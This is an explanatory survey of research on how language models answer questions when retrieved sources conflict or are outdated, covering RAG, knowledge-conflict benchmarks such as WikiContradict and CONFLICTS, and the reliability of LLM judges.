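# Evaluating how language models answer when their sources conflict or are out of date

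## Grounded question answering and the ways its evidence can disagree

Grounded question answering is the task of answering a question from documents supplied to a language model, rather than from the model's memory alone. A search assistant does this when it reads web pages before replying, as does a company chatbot that looks things up in the staff handbook. These systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant passages and puts them in the model's prompt for it to answer from. RAG is appealing because a model's memory stops at the end of its training, while anyone can add new documents to a collection at any time. But adding a new document does not remove the old one, so many collections hold last year's price list beside this year's. Web searches can also return incorrect pages alongside correct ones.

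Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and basic shape. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. The search component, or retriever, turned every passage and the incoming question into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and returned the handful of passages whose vectors best matched the question's. The generator, which is the language model that reads the passages and writes the answer, then took over. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* was a sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

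p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor measures how well a passage matches the question. The second measures how likely the generator is to write *y* after reading that passage. The formula has no term for the passage's date or reliability. Most systems today skip the sum and paste the best-matching passages into one prompt, which leaves the generator to resolve any disagreements among them.

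Lewis and colleagues also ran an early test of how outdated documents affect answers. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked who held each post while the system searched Wikipedia from one of those two dates. The system named the correct leader 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018 when the Wikipedia edition matched the year in question. Accuracy fell to 12% and 4% in the two mismatched cases, which shows that the answers depended largely on the retrieved passages. However, each run used a single edition, and most real collections are never replaced that completely.

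A conflict can enter at any step. The collection may contain contradictory documents. The retriever may mix pages about two different things that share a name. Cutting pages into short passages can remove the date or heading that would have explained a difference. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) describes newer "agentic" systems as chaining prompts, running steps in parallel and evaluating their own output. These systems repeat some of the steps above several times for one question. The generator also uses its own memory as a source, which may disagree with the retrieved passages.

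### Conflict with the model's memory

Two or more supplied passages conflict when their answers to the same question cannot all be true. The passages may also agree with one another but contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a simple example. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final learned that Argentina were the champions, and a supplied sentence about Spain's win contradicts this.

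The classic test is entity substitution. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and asked again. In their example, the altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers "Germany". They measured how often models gave the original answer, counting only responses that gave either the original or the substitute. On questions like those in training, that share rose from under 15% to at least 50% as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The swaps were crude, and human graders found 84% of the altered passages grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, refined the method with 1,294 questions on topics such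 as drug doses and Olympic records, and varied how far the altered document was from the truth. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models were more likely to repeat modest errors than absurd ones; for example, GPT-4o repeated a maximum drug dose inflated by half, but not one inflated tenfold.

Current models lean further towards the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 98% and 99% of the time. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates dropped to 84% and 85%. Instructing models to answer from their own knowledge cut the rate much further, to between 6% and 71% across the five models tested. Fouilhé and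 colleagues found in 31 open models that rewording the question alone could shift reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. These results therefore depend on the set-up of the test at least as much as on the model. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that facts that change over time or remain in dispute are the hardest for a supplied document to override, which matters especially for outdated information.

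In these experiments, unlike tests of conflict between passages, the right answer depends on what the user wants. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes users who want only the documents' answer from users who want the documents first or the model's memory first, and the same question can have a different correct answer for each. It is also hard to tell what produced an answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retrieved page claiming that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model that says it doesn't may have caught the error or ignored the page altogether.

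When two passages disagree, the prompt contains at least some of the grounds for choosing between them, such as dates, publishers and the number of sources on each side, and a grader can check these too. The model can also report the disagreement to the user. Its memory still affects its choice, though. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which models given conflicting passages preferred the one that matched their training. A model can therefore pick the right passage without relying on the evidence.

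### Why passages disagree

Most of the disagreements that benchmarks test have one of four causes. An imaginary Orrin Museum, named after an imaginary painter, can illustrate all four.

Suppose someone asks what an adult ticket costs. A visitor page from 2023 lists 9 euros and one from 2026 lists 12. The older page is a superseded passage, which means it was once correct but has since been replaced. A careful person would answer 12 euros and might add that the price has gone up. If neither page had a date, they would look for one or say they didn't know which price was current.

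Someone might ask when a museum opened. The museum's own archive and a newspaper from the time both give 1931, while a travel blog gives 1913. The blog is wrong, so a careful answerer says 1931 and does not mention the blog.

The question "Where is the Orrin Museum?" is ambiguous because a railway museum in another city has the same name. The passages give different addresses but do not contradict each other, since each address is correct for its own museum. A model that misses this distinction may blend the two museums into one. A good reply gives both addresses and says which museum each belongs to, or asks which museum the person means.

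Finally, someone asks whether Orrin painted the museum's most famous portrait herself. One art historian attributes it to her, another to a pupil, and no surviving document settles the matter. A careful answerer explains who holds which view and does not choose between them. A silent choice, which gives one of several conflicting answers without mentioning that the sources disagree, does the most harm in this case. For the ticket price, a silent choice of 12 euros would have served the visitor well enough.

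These cases can look alike on the page, since the two ticket prices and the two opening years are both pairs of numbers. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) separates them by whether each piece of evidence was true at its own time. The old price was once correct, but the blog's date never was. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that sorts questions into five categories, each with an expected behaviour. It distinguishes compatible answers from a real dispute by whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once. A reader could accept both museum addresses but not both attributions of the portrait.

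### How often search results conflict

The most cited estimate of how often sources conflict comes from Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), who built the QACC dataset for *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*. They took factual questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous, searched Google for each one and kept up to ten results. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then read the snippet under each result. Only 12 of the 41 workers who took the qualifying exam passed it. Each question went to one worker, who considered every snippet separately and marked a conflict if the snippets gave more than one answer. About 25% of the 1,510 questions had conflicts, and those questions had an average of 2.47 different answers.

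The workers also explained how they chose the correct answer. Most often they chose the one that the most results supported. They also considered the source's trustworthiness, their own common sense and, less often, the publication date. Counting results works poorly when information goes out of date, because old pages can easily outnumber the page that corrects them.

To check the labels, one of the researchers redid 50 questions and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement they would reach by luck:

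κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each mark a quarter of the questions as conflicting. If they marked at random, they would agree on 62.5% of the questions, mostly because both would usually mark "no conflict". If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.6. QACC's kappa was 0.615. Assuming the same 25% rate, the researcher and workers disagreed on about seven of the 50 questions, which is a fair amount of noise in a sample where only 12 or 13 should contain a conflict.

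The 25% figure may also be too high as an estimate of real contradiction, because Liu and colleagues deliberately counted any difference between answers, a looser standard than logical contradiction. Snippets also create differences of their own. Cattan and colleagues found that a search for when Toyota "first came" returned snippets with 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles were about different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car. The figure is a better estimate of the share of questions for which a RAG system reading snippets finds more than one candidate answer.

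Models do worse on questions that produce conflicting results. GPT-4o-mini, shown one worked example, matched the reference answer exactly on 54% of QACC's questions without a conflict and 43% of those with one. Some of that gap may exist because questions that produce conflicting results are harder even without the conflict.

### Question sets and graders

Later benchmarks reuse material from several older collections besides QACC. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, along with a commitment to keep it up to date. Its 600 questions include some whose answers never change, change slowly or change fast, and some that rest on a false premise. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduced ConflictingQA, which pairs contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, with real web pages on both sides.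 *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 36,098 questions generated from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Each question is about a name that several people, places or things share, and comes with a document for each of them.

A computer can grade QACC's short answers by comparing strings of text. That does not work for the portrait question, where a good answer runs to several sentences and can be worded in many ways. Many benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge typically receives the question, a reference answer, the answer under test and a grading rule, and returns a verdict. Vu and colleagues built one for FreshQA, with a few graded examples in its prompt. Under their relaxed rule, only the main answer had to be right, while under the strict rule, every claim in the response had to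 be accurate and current. The judge agreed with human graders on 96.5% of answers under the relaxed rule and 96% under the strict rule. On a sample of 100 answers, two human graders agreed with each other 99% of the time under the relaxed rule and 96% under the strict rule.

Those are raw percentages, which can make a judge look better than it is because, unlike kappa, they don't correct for chance agreement. The weakest model in the FreshQA study got 0.8% of the questions right, so a judge that marked all its answers wrong without reading them would have agreed with an accurate human grader 99.2% of the time. That judge's kappa would have been zero. Lee and colleagues do report kappa for the human labels behind AmbigDocs. Two people sorted 125 model answers into five types, from complete to wrongly merged, with a kappa of 0.85.

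Conflicting sources make a judge's work even harder. A judge without a reference answer must check a response against the same contradictory passages the model was given, so it may accept an answer because an outdated passage supports it.

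## WikiContradict: two equally trusted passages that contradict each other

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem by showing the grader both conflicting answers and accepting only a response that reports them as a disagreement. Each of its 253 questions, drawn from Wikipedia, comes with two passages that contradict each other and the answer that each passage supports. For every question, the model should give both answers, make clear that they conflict and not favour either one.

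### From editors' tags to questions

Wikipedia's volunteer editors flag problems in articles with maintenance tags, three of which mark contradictions within one article or between two. In February 2024, Hou and colleagues at IBM Research collected about 1,200 articles with these three tags. They checked 261 tags by hand, reading the article, any comment the editor had left and, if necessary, the article's edit history and discussion page. For example, one editor had tagged an article about a Chinese army division without saying why. The researchers found the reason in the edit history: the article said the division disbanded in April 1956 but then described three more years of its activities. Only 130 of the 261 tags were valid.

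For each valid tag, the researchers copied the two passages, replaced pronouns with names so that each passage made sense alone, and wrote at least one question that the passages answered differently. The whole process took about half an hour per tag and produced nearly two questions on average. As a result, many of the 253 questions share a contradiction with another.

About 64% of the contradictions are explicit. For example, according to one passage about Chartreuse, a liqueur that French monks make, three monks know the secret recipe, but according to the other, only two do. The remaining 36% are implicit, which means the reader has to infer something to see the conflict. In a question about the sinking of the liner Lusitania, one passage gives the number of survivors. The other gives only the 1,959 people aboard and the 1,195 who died, so the reader must subtract to get 764 survivors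 and compare that with the first passage's figure.

Both passages come from the same encyclopedia, and usually from the same article, so a model cannot choose between them by publisher. The researchers also removed citation marks, which might have shown that only one statement had a source. Nothing in the prompt favors either passage, much as with the disputed museum portrait, so a model that answers "two monks" has either guessed or relied on its memory. A person could look up the number of monks elsewhere, unlike the portrait's attribution, but a model that has only these two passages can do no better than report both numbers.

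Contradictions like these are not especially rare, even in a generally trusted source. In the seminar talk *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) quotes an estimate that about 3.3% (±1.7 percentage points) of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it.

### What counts as a correct answer

Hou and colleagues graded responses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the Chartreuse question, a correct response says that either three or two monks know the secret recipe and that the two statements contradict each other. Partially correct responses include "Two monks know the secret recipe" and any response that mentions both numbers but sides with one. A response is incorrect if it contains neither number or presents both as true.

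Small differences in wording can change a response's grade. The researchers also wrote worked examples for an automatic judge, including one about the age of the world's oldest living person. A response that gives her age as "either 117 years old or 115 years old" is correct, but one that gives her age as both 115 and 117 is incorrect, because a person can't be two ages at once. A response that gives only 117, without mentioning the conflict, is partially correct, so it is graded higher than the one that gives both ages as true.

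The middle grade, "partially correct", also covers both responses that hide the conflict and responses that report it but take a side, so the scores don't measure how often models chose silently. Responses don't get extra credit for being factually right either. In another worked example, the accepted answers for the number of United Nations members are 193 and 194. The real number is 193, but a response that firmly said so would still get only partial credit.

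### Human grades and the automatic judge

WikiContradict tested five models, which answered each question from memory, with each passage alone, and with both together. A final prompt supplied both passages and hinted at a conflict by asking for an answer that reflected the whole context, "even if the answer contains contradictory information".

Two of the researchers graded each response to a sample of 55 questions, then dropped seven questions whose contradictions were not clear enough, leaving 48. Cohen's kappa between graders ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 depending on the prompt, and was 0.67 for the prompt with both passages and no hint. Seven out of 55 is a fairly high rate for material that people had already checked by hand, and some questions outside the sample may have the same problem.

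With a single passage, the models answered correctly 83% to 98% of the time. With both passages and no hint, they gave a fully correct answer only 2% to 10% of the time, and most of the other responses were partially correct. With the hint, the range rose to 10% to 44%. Llama-3-70B gained the most, going from 5 to 21 correct answers out of 48, while GPT-4 went from 3 to 5. Llama's improvement came mainly from explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13% to 60%, compared with a rise from 6% to 18% on implicit ones.

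Models did much better when simply asked whether the passages conflicted, and GPT-4 identified about 90% of the contradictions. But when the researchers edited the passages so that they agreed, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as consistent, and it often invented a conflict. Its high detection rate therefore partly reflects a tendency to report conflicts whether or not they exist. Only one person graded each response in these extra tests.

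Grading by hand is slow, so Hou and colleagues also built an LLM judge by giving Llama-3-70B the grading rules and worked examples. The judge gave the same grade as humans on 85% of 240 responses to the hinted prompt. As with FreshQA's judge, that percentage overstates how well the judge grades, since humans had graded about 70% of those responses as partially correct. When the judge graded a response as correct, humans agreed 73% of the time.

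The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers in these 2024 tests.

| Model | Human grades, 48 questions, no hint | Human grades, 48 questions, hint | Judge, 48 questions, hint | Judge, all 253 questions, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 10 | 44 | 44 | 46 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4 | 23 | 23 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 21 | 40 | 51 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 15 | 17 | 38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 10 | 8 | 15 |

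Mistral-7B, one of the smallest models, scores highest on the full set, but probably only because of the judge's mistakes. The model often gave both answers and tried to reconcile them, which the judge mistook for reporting a conflict. Mixtral's score on the full set is more than double its score on the 48 hand-graded questions, so either those questions were harder or the judge made more mistakes on the rest. These scores are out of date, since none of the models is close to the best available at the end of 2026.

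### Two names hidden in the news

An experiment from April 2026 tested newer models on a similar problem, but with much more text. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, combined up to 34 news articles, about 25,000 words in all, and also made shorter versions of about 1,000 words. They hid two conflicting sentences in different articles. In one example, a sentence names John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of a band called Cinderfax, and the other names John Ashwren. The model must then say who the original lead vocalist was. The researchers invented the band, so the model cannot answer from memory.

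Each of 12 models answered 2,400 of these questions at each length. At 1,000 words, the models named only one person in 98.8% of their answers and both people in 0.3%. GPT-5.2 named only one person in all 2,400 of its answers. At 25,000 words, the share of answers that named only one person fell to 85%, while 15% named neither. The models had not become better at reporting conflicts, since only 27 of the 28,800 answers named both people.

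The text supported each of the single names, so a check for unsupported statements would not have caught the problem. Kurfalı calls this failure "conflict blindness" to distinguish it from hallucination, in which nothing in the text supports the answer.

The scoring was more lenient than in WikiContradict. A program counted the model as having noticed the conflict whenever its answer included both names, even if the answer didn't mention a disagreement. But some of the planted conflicts were less clear-cut than the one about Cinderfax. Other questions asked for a company's chief executive or a newspaper's editor, and a new person can take either job between two news stories.

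Each text mixed two of five languages: Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. To find out whether language affected the choice, Östling and Kurfalı made two versions of each text, with the languages of the planted sentences swapped. If a model named whichever man's sentence was in English, Delcroft in one version and Ashwren in the other, they counted that pair as a win for English. By their counts for the longest texts, language decided about a third of pairs overall, and just over half for GPT-5.2. The researchers give a figure below 10%, but they divided the count for one combination of languages by the total for all ten. Where language did decide, the models clearly disfavoured Russian against every other language, although they could find a Russian statement when nothing contradicted it. In the longest texts they tended to favour Chinese, but GPT-5.2 favoured English, which beat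 Chinese in 72 pairs and lost in 5. Many models also tended to favour the language of the question.

In an earlier, English-only experiment, *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) found that models were more likely to choose a statement that appeared several times. The spelling of an invented name also affected which statement they chose.

### Whether the answer format forces a silent choice

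One objection to the multilingual results is that the prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", so a model that obeyed it could not explain that the articles disagree. Östling and Kurfalı included this instruction to imitate a user who wants only a name, then repeated part of the experiment without it.

| Model and text length | Both names, with the instruction | Both names, without it |
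|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 of 3,000 | 1,113 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5 nano, 1,000 words | 1 of 3,000 | 367 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5 nano, 25,000 words | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 |

The objection is partly right. Without the instruction, GPT-5.2 named both people in 37% of its answers to the short texts, compared with almost none when the instruction was included. The original result is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5.2 would answer someone who left the format open. But GPT-5.2 still named only one person 63% of the time, even though the texts were only about two pages long and it was free to say more. GPT-5 nano named only one 88% of the time, and in the long texts it almost never named both under either prompt. The researchers published no such comparison for GPT-5.2 on the long texts. They also ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting, and more reasoning might have helped.

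The earlier English-only experiment had no instruction about format. Kurfalı and Östling hid three incompatible statements in 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, followed by a question and the word "Answer:". Ten models, most of them small, gave a single answer 83% of the time on average. But in a trial with 50 texts, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently identified the contradiction and usually did not give a single answer. They may have done so much better than the newer GPT-5.2 because their task was easier. It had three conflicting statements instead of two, and *Who's Who* (2024) found that models generally do better on questions with more conflicting answers.

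Giving models a way to decline does not solve the problem either. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, asked models to calculate a person's tax from a short description, and to return either a dollar amount or "null" if the facts did not determine the answer. In 108 cases, the researchers had added a contradiction, such as a couple who filed both jointly and separately. The four models best at the calculations, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned null in at most 15% of these cases, and in 63% to 76% they gave the same amount as for the description without the contradiction. They did return null when a necessary figure was missing, so they evidently understood the option.

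When prompted only to check the facts, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. They also raised few false alarms, unlike GPT-4 in the WikiContradict tests. Returning null whenever the check found a contradiction would lower a system's accuracy on sound cases by at most about 5 percentage points. These contradictions were within a single description rather than between separate passages, but the results suggest that models can often detect conflicts that they don't flag while doing another task.

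A prompt can also ask for an answer along with a separate flag for any conflict. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *X-MADAM-RAG*, tested this on short Chinese and English snippets with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which flagged 74% of the conflicts. However, the snippets were very formulaic, using phrases such as "the answer is", and a simple pattern-matching program with no language model got a perfect score. After the researchers rewrote the snippets in more natural prose, the program scored zero and the model flagged 62% of the conflicts in a sample of 100 examples. They did not test the same prompt without the flag, so it is unclear how much the flag helped.

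Business prompts often contain many instructions. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) took real questions from company systems in China and added about eight instructions to each, on matters such as tone, layout and length. In 309 cases the documents contradicted each other, usually because the researchers had planted a conflict. Of the 13 models tested, GPT-4.1 recognised the fewest conflicts (18.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 the most (44.3%). Recognition was generally higher when the instructions included rules for handling evidence, such as what to do when sources disagree. But the researchers did not assign those rules at random. Legal questions had almost twice as many as web searches, so subject matter could explain some of the difference.

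## CONFLICTS: whether the answer suits the kind of disagreement

On WikiContradict, the right response is always to give both answers and say that they conflict. A search assistant that did this for every question would be tiresome to use, because it would present last year's ticket price as a serious alternative to this year's. CONFLICTS, a benchmark from Google Research, tests whether models can adjust their answers to the kind of disagreement. Cattan and colleagues sorted 458 questions into five categories according to how the search results for each question relate to one another. Each category has an expected behaviour, the kind of answer they count as right.

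| Category | Example question | Expected behaviour | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without alternatives or doubts | 161 |
| Complementary information | What does "CI" mean in the police? | Combine the correct answers, but not as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Say that the sources disagree and summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
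| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the current answer; mentioning older ones is optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source and rely on the sound ones | 5 |

Apart from "no conflict", the categories match the four causes of disagreement at the imaginary Orrin Museum. Differences in detail don't count as conflicts, such as when one page dates the Titanic's departure to 10 April 1912 and another to April 1912. "CI" can stand for "confidential informant" or "circle inspector", and both are right. The false *Prison Break* source gave the release date as 30 May 2017, but that was when the season ended, and it had begun on 4 April.

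Cattan and colleagues describe 65% of the questions as conflicting, but that includes questions whose sources give complementary information and are compatible. In 182 of the questions, or about 40%, the answers cannot all be true. Neither figure is an estimate of how often sources conflict in ordinary searches, since the researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreement.

### How the questions got their labels

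The questions came from existing collections: 162 from ConflictingQA, 95 from FreshQA, 55 from QACC and 146 from SituatedQA. The answers to SituatedQA's questions depend on the place or date the person asking has in mind. ConflictingQA already included web pages. For the rest, the researchers searched Google and kept up to ten results. They downloaded the full pages, not just the snippets, and used a retrieval model to pick the few hundred words of each page that best matched the question. Each question has an average of 9.2 results, with publication dates where available.

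A question about a fast-changing fact can return ten up-to-date pages, so a question's origin was not enough to determine its category. Two annotators with linguistic expertise read each question's results and independently chose a category. They could choose "other", but never did. They then discussed any disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. To speed up the reading, the annotators also saw the answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave from each result alone, but were told to treat these answers only as hints. They wrote down the correct answer where a question had only one. The researchers dropped 18 questions for which Google had found nothing relevant.

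Cattan and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed before their discussion. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) do report agreement in *From Evidence to Judgment*, which applies the same five categories to a larger collection that includes material from CONFLICTS. Two people reviewed each training example, and they agreed on the category 83% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.77). Agreement was 95% when reviewers screened questions for a separate test set. A model that disagrees with the official label on a few questions in a hundred may therefore just be reading borderline cases differently.

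The five misinformation questions are too few for a meaningful score. The researchers suggest that false pages rarely reach Google's first ten results because search engines rank them low. When reporting results by category, the researchers combine these questions with the outdated-information ones, so the combined score almost entirely reflects how models handle outdated information.

### Three scores for one answer

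CONFLICTS uses an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to give each model three scores. Answer recall is the share of responses that contain the correct answer. It covers only the 228 questions with a single correct answer, which fall in the no-conflict, outdated and misinformation categories. For factual grounding, the judge checks every sentence against the search results, and the score is the share of factual sentences that the results support. Expected behaviour is the share of responses that treat the disagreement as the category requires.

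One question is how many people have been on the International Space Station. The search results gave counts from different years, the latest being 279 as of March 2024. Suppose a model replies that one source gives 279 and another gives 258. The reply contains the right number, so it passes on recall, and a source supports each number, so it passes on grounding. But it fails on expected behaviour, because it presents the May 2022 count of 258 as a competing estimate. Cattan and colleagues accept a response that gives 279 first and then mentions 258 as an older figure. The real response they reject is worse than the hypothetical one, because it gives 258 and "over 260", with a citation for each, and never mentions 279.

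A model can also behave as the category requires and still be wrong. If it gives a single wrong date for the Titanic's departure, it has answered directly and without hedging, and only the other two scores would show the mistake.

### Recognising the kind of disagreement

To respond appropriately, a model has to work out what kind of disagreement its sources have. Cattan and colleagues tested this separately by giving five models the question, the search results and a definition of each category. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, choosing the annotators' category 65.3% of the time, and the other four scored between 53% and 61%. Always guessing "no conflict" would score 35%.

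Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test with newer models in October 2026, using the same prompt. They used 52 questions to choose settings and reported results on the other 406. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. More reasoning did not help, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell to 66.7% when it used its default amount instead of the minimum. The researchers also tested 11 "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. These scored between 50% and 67%, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions at 66.3%. Progress over 16 months was slow, although the researchers did not test any developer's largest models.

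Their rerun of Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 458 questions scored 60.7%, almost five points below the published result. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, and the original paper leaves out some details of the set-up. Either way, differences of a few points between papers mean little here.

Conflicting opinions are among the easiest categories for models to recognise. Khatri and colleagues score each category by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 on conflicting opinions but only 59 to 61 on no conflict, complementary information and outdated information. The gap was much smaller for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 75 on conflicting opinions and 66 to 72 on those three. Removing every publication date from the search results made no significant difference to any model's accuracy, so the models probably spot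 old information from wording such as "former" or "as of".

Khatri and colleagues made up for the lack of misinformation by taking 96 questions without a conflict and changing the correct answer in one search result to a plausible wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of the altered sets of results as misinformation, but only 3% of the originals. In another 20% of the altered sets, it reported some other kind of difference between the sources. In the remaining 28%, it missed the planted answer completely, even though the other results contradicted it.

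### Answering with and without the category

Cattan and colleagues then had the models answer the questions, with citations, using four prompting strategies:

- The vanilla prompt supplies only the question and the search results.
- The pipeline has two steps. The model first predicts the category, and a second prompt then adds a description of that category to the vanilla prompt.
- The taxonomy-aware prompt describes all five categories and asks the model to choose one and answer the question in a single response.
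- The oracle prompt adds a description of the category that the annotators chose. A real system has no such label, so this prompt shows how well a model could do if it never misjudged the disagreement.

The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the expected behaviour.

| Model | Vanilla | Pipeline | Taxonomy-aware | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
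| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |
| Average | 64.5 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 88.7 |

Average scores were higher than with the vanilla prompt by 9.0 points for the pipeline, 6.8 for the taxonomy-aware prompt and 24.2 for the oracle. The paper's text gives the taxonomy-aware gain as 5.5 points, which does not match its table. Much of the taxonomy-aware gain comes from Gemma, which improved by 16.8 points, while the other five rows improved by 4.8 on average.

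The other two scores varied little across the four prompts, with average recall between 89.2% and 89.6% and average grounding between 93.6% and 94.6%. A team that tracked only those scores would have seen no reason to prefer the oracle's answers, even though far more of them handled the disagreement properly.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, also found that it helps to fit the answer to the type of conflict. Their system sorts conflicts into three types before it answers. It picks the most credible source for factual conflicts and the newest for temporal ones, and presents every viewpoint when opinions differ. On 500 questions, most of them with conflicts that GPT-4o had inserted, the system answered 71.4% correctly. Without the sorting step, it treated every conflict as factual and accuracy fell to 63.5%. Even the full system answered only 60.4% of the opinion questions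 correctly, a lower share than for any other type.

### One-sided answers and needless hedging

Cattan and colleagues published results by category for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, which show which categories account for the pipeline's gain. They report similar trends in the other models.

| Prompt | Conflicting opinions | Outdated information and misinformation | Complementary information | No conflict |
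|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 36.2 | 74.2 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| Pipeline | 73.3 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 74.7 |
| Taxonomy-aware | 69.8 | 78.8 | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Oracle | 87.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 90.1 |

The pipeline's whole net benefit for this model came from disputed questions. The model handled 36.2% of them as expected with the plain prompt and 73.3% with the pipeline, a gain of about 43 questions. The pipeline made no difference on complementary information, gained about one question on outdated information and misinformation, and lost about six on questions without a conflict. The model could usually recognise a dispute when asked about it, but often failed to mention it when the prompt asked only for an answer, much like the models that missed contradictions while calculating taxes.

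The researchers read 40 responses from this model that had failed on expected behaviour. On disputed questions, the model either gave a single viewpoint or mentioned several while clearly favouring one. For example, the sources for a question about the origin of the hot dog contained competing claims from Frankfurt and Vienna, but one failed response covered only the Chicago-style hot dog. Responses to complementary questions often had a similar fault. When asked who has the biggest airport, a model named the largest by area and didn't mention that another airport handles the most passengers.

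When the sources agreed or one answer was out of date, the usual mistake was needless hedging, which means expressing doubt or listing alternatives when the evidence supports one answer. WikiContradict's main test cannot detect this error because every question in it involves a real contradiction. A model that hedged on everything could do well on WikiContradict, but it would fail most of the 228 questions in CONFLICTS that have a single correct answer.

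A prompt that reduces one of these two errors can easily increase the other. The pipeline's small loss on questions without a conflict, from 78.4% to 74.7%, is probably an example. If the model wrongly predicts a dispute, its second prompt describes one, and the model presents a settled fact as debated. Going by these two rates alone, the pipeline would do more good than harm as long as users asked at least one disputed question for every ten without a conflict. A general search engine might meet that condition, but a system that looks up part numbers probably wouldn't.

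### How far to trust the judge

The judge receives the question, the response, the correct category with its expected behaviour, and a few examples of good and bad responses. It doesn't receive the search results, so it can't check whether the number that a response calls current is the newest one available. Answer recall should catch that mistake. But if a response gives two sides of a dispute and omits a third, neither of the other scores would catch the omission, because recall does not cover disputed questions and grounding checks only what the response includes. The judge also relies on the annotators' category. If they labelled a real dispute as complementary information, it will penalise a response for presenting a debate.

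Cattan and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on 100 examples and found it was right 89% of the time. They don't say how many of those examples were good responses, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If about 65% were good, as under the vanilla prompt, 89% agreement would mean a kappa of roughly 0.76. If 88% were good, as under the oracle prompt, kappa would be only about 0.48.

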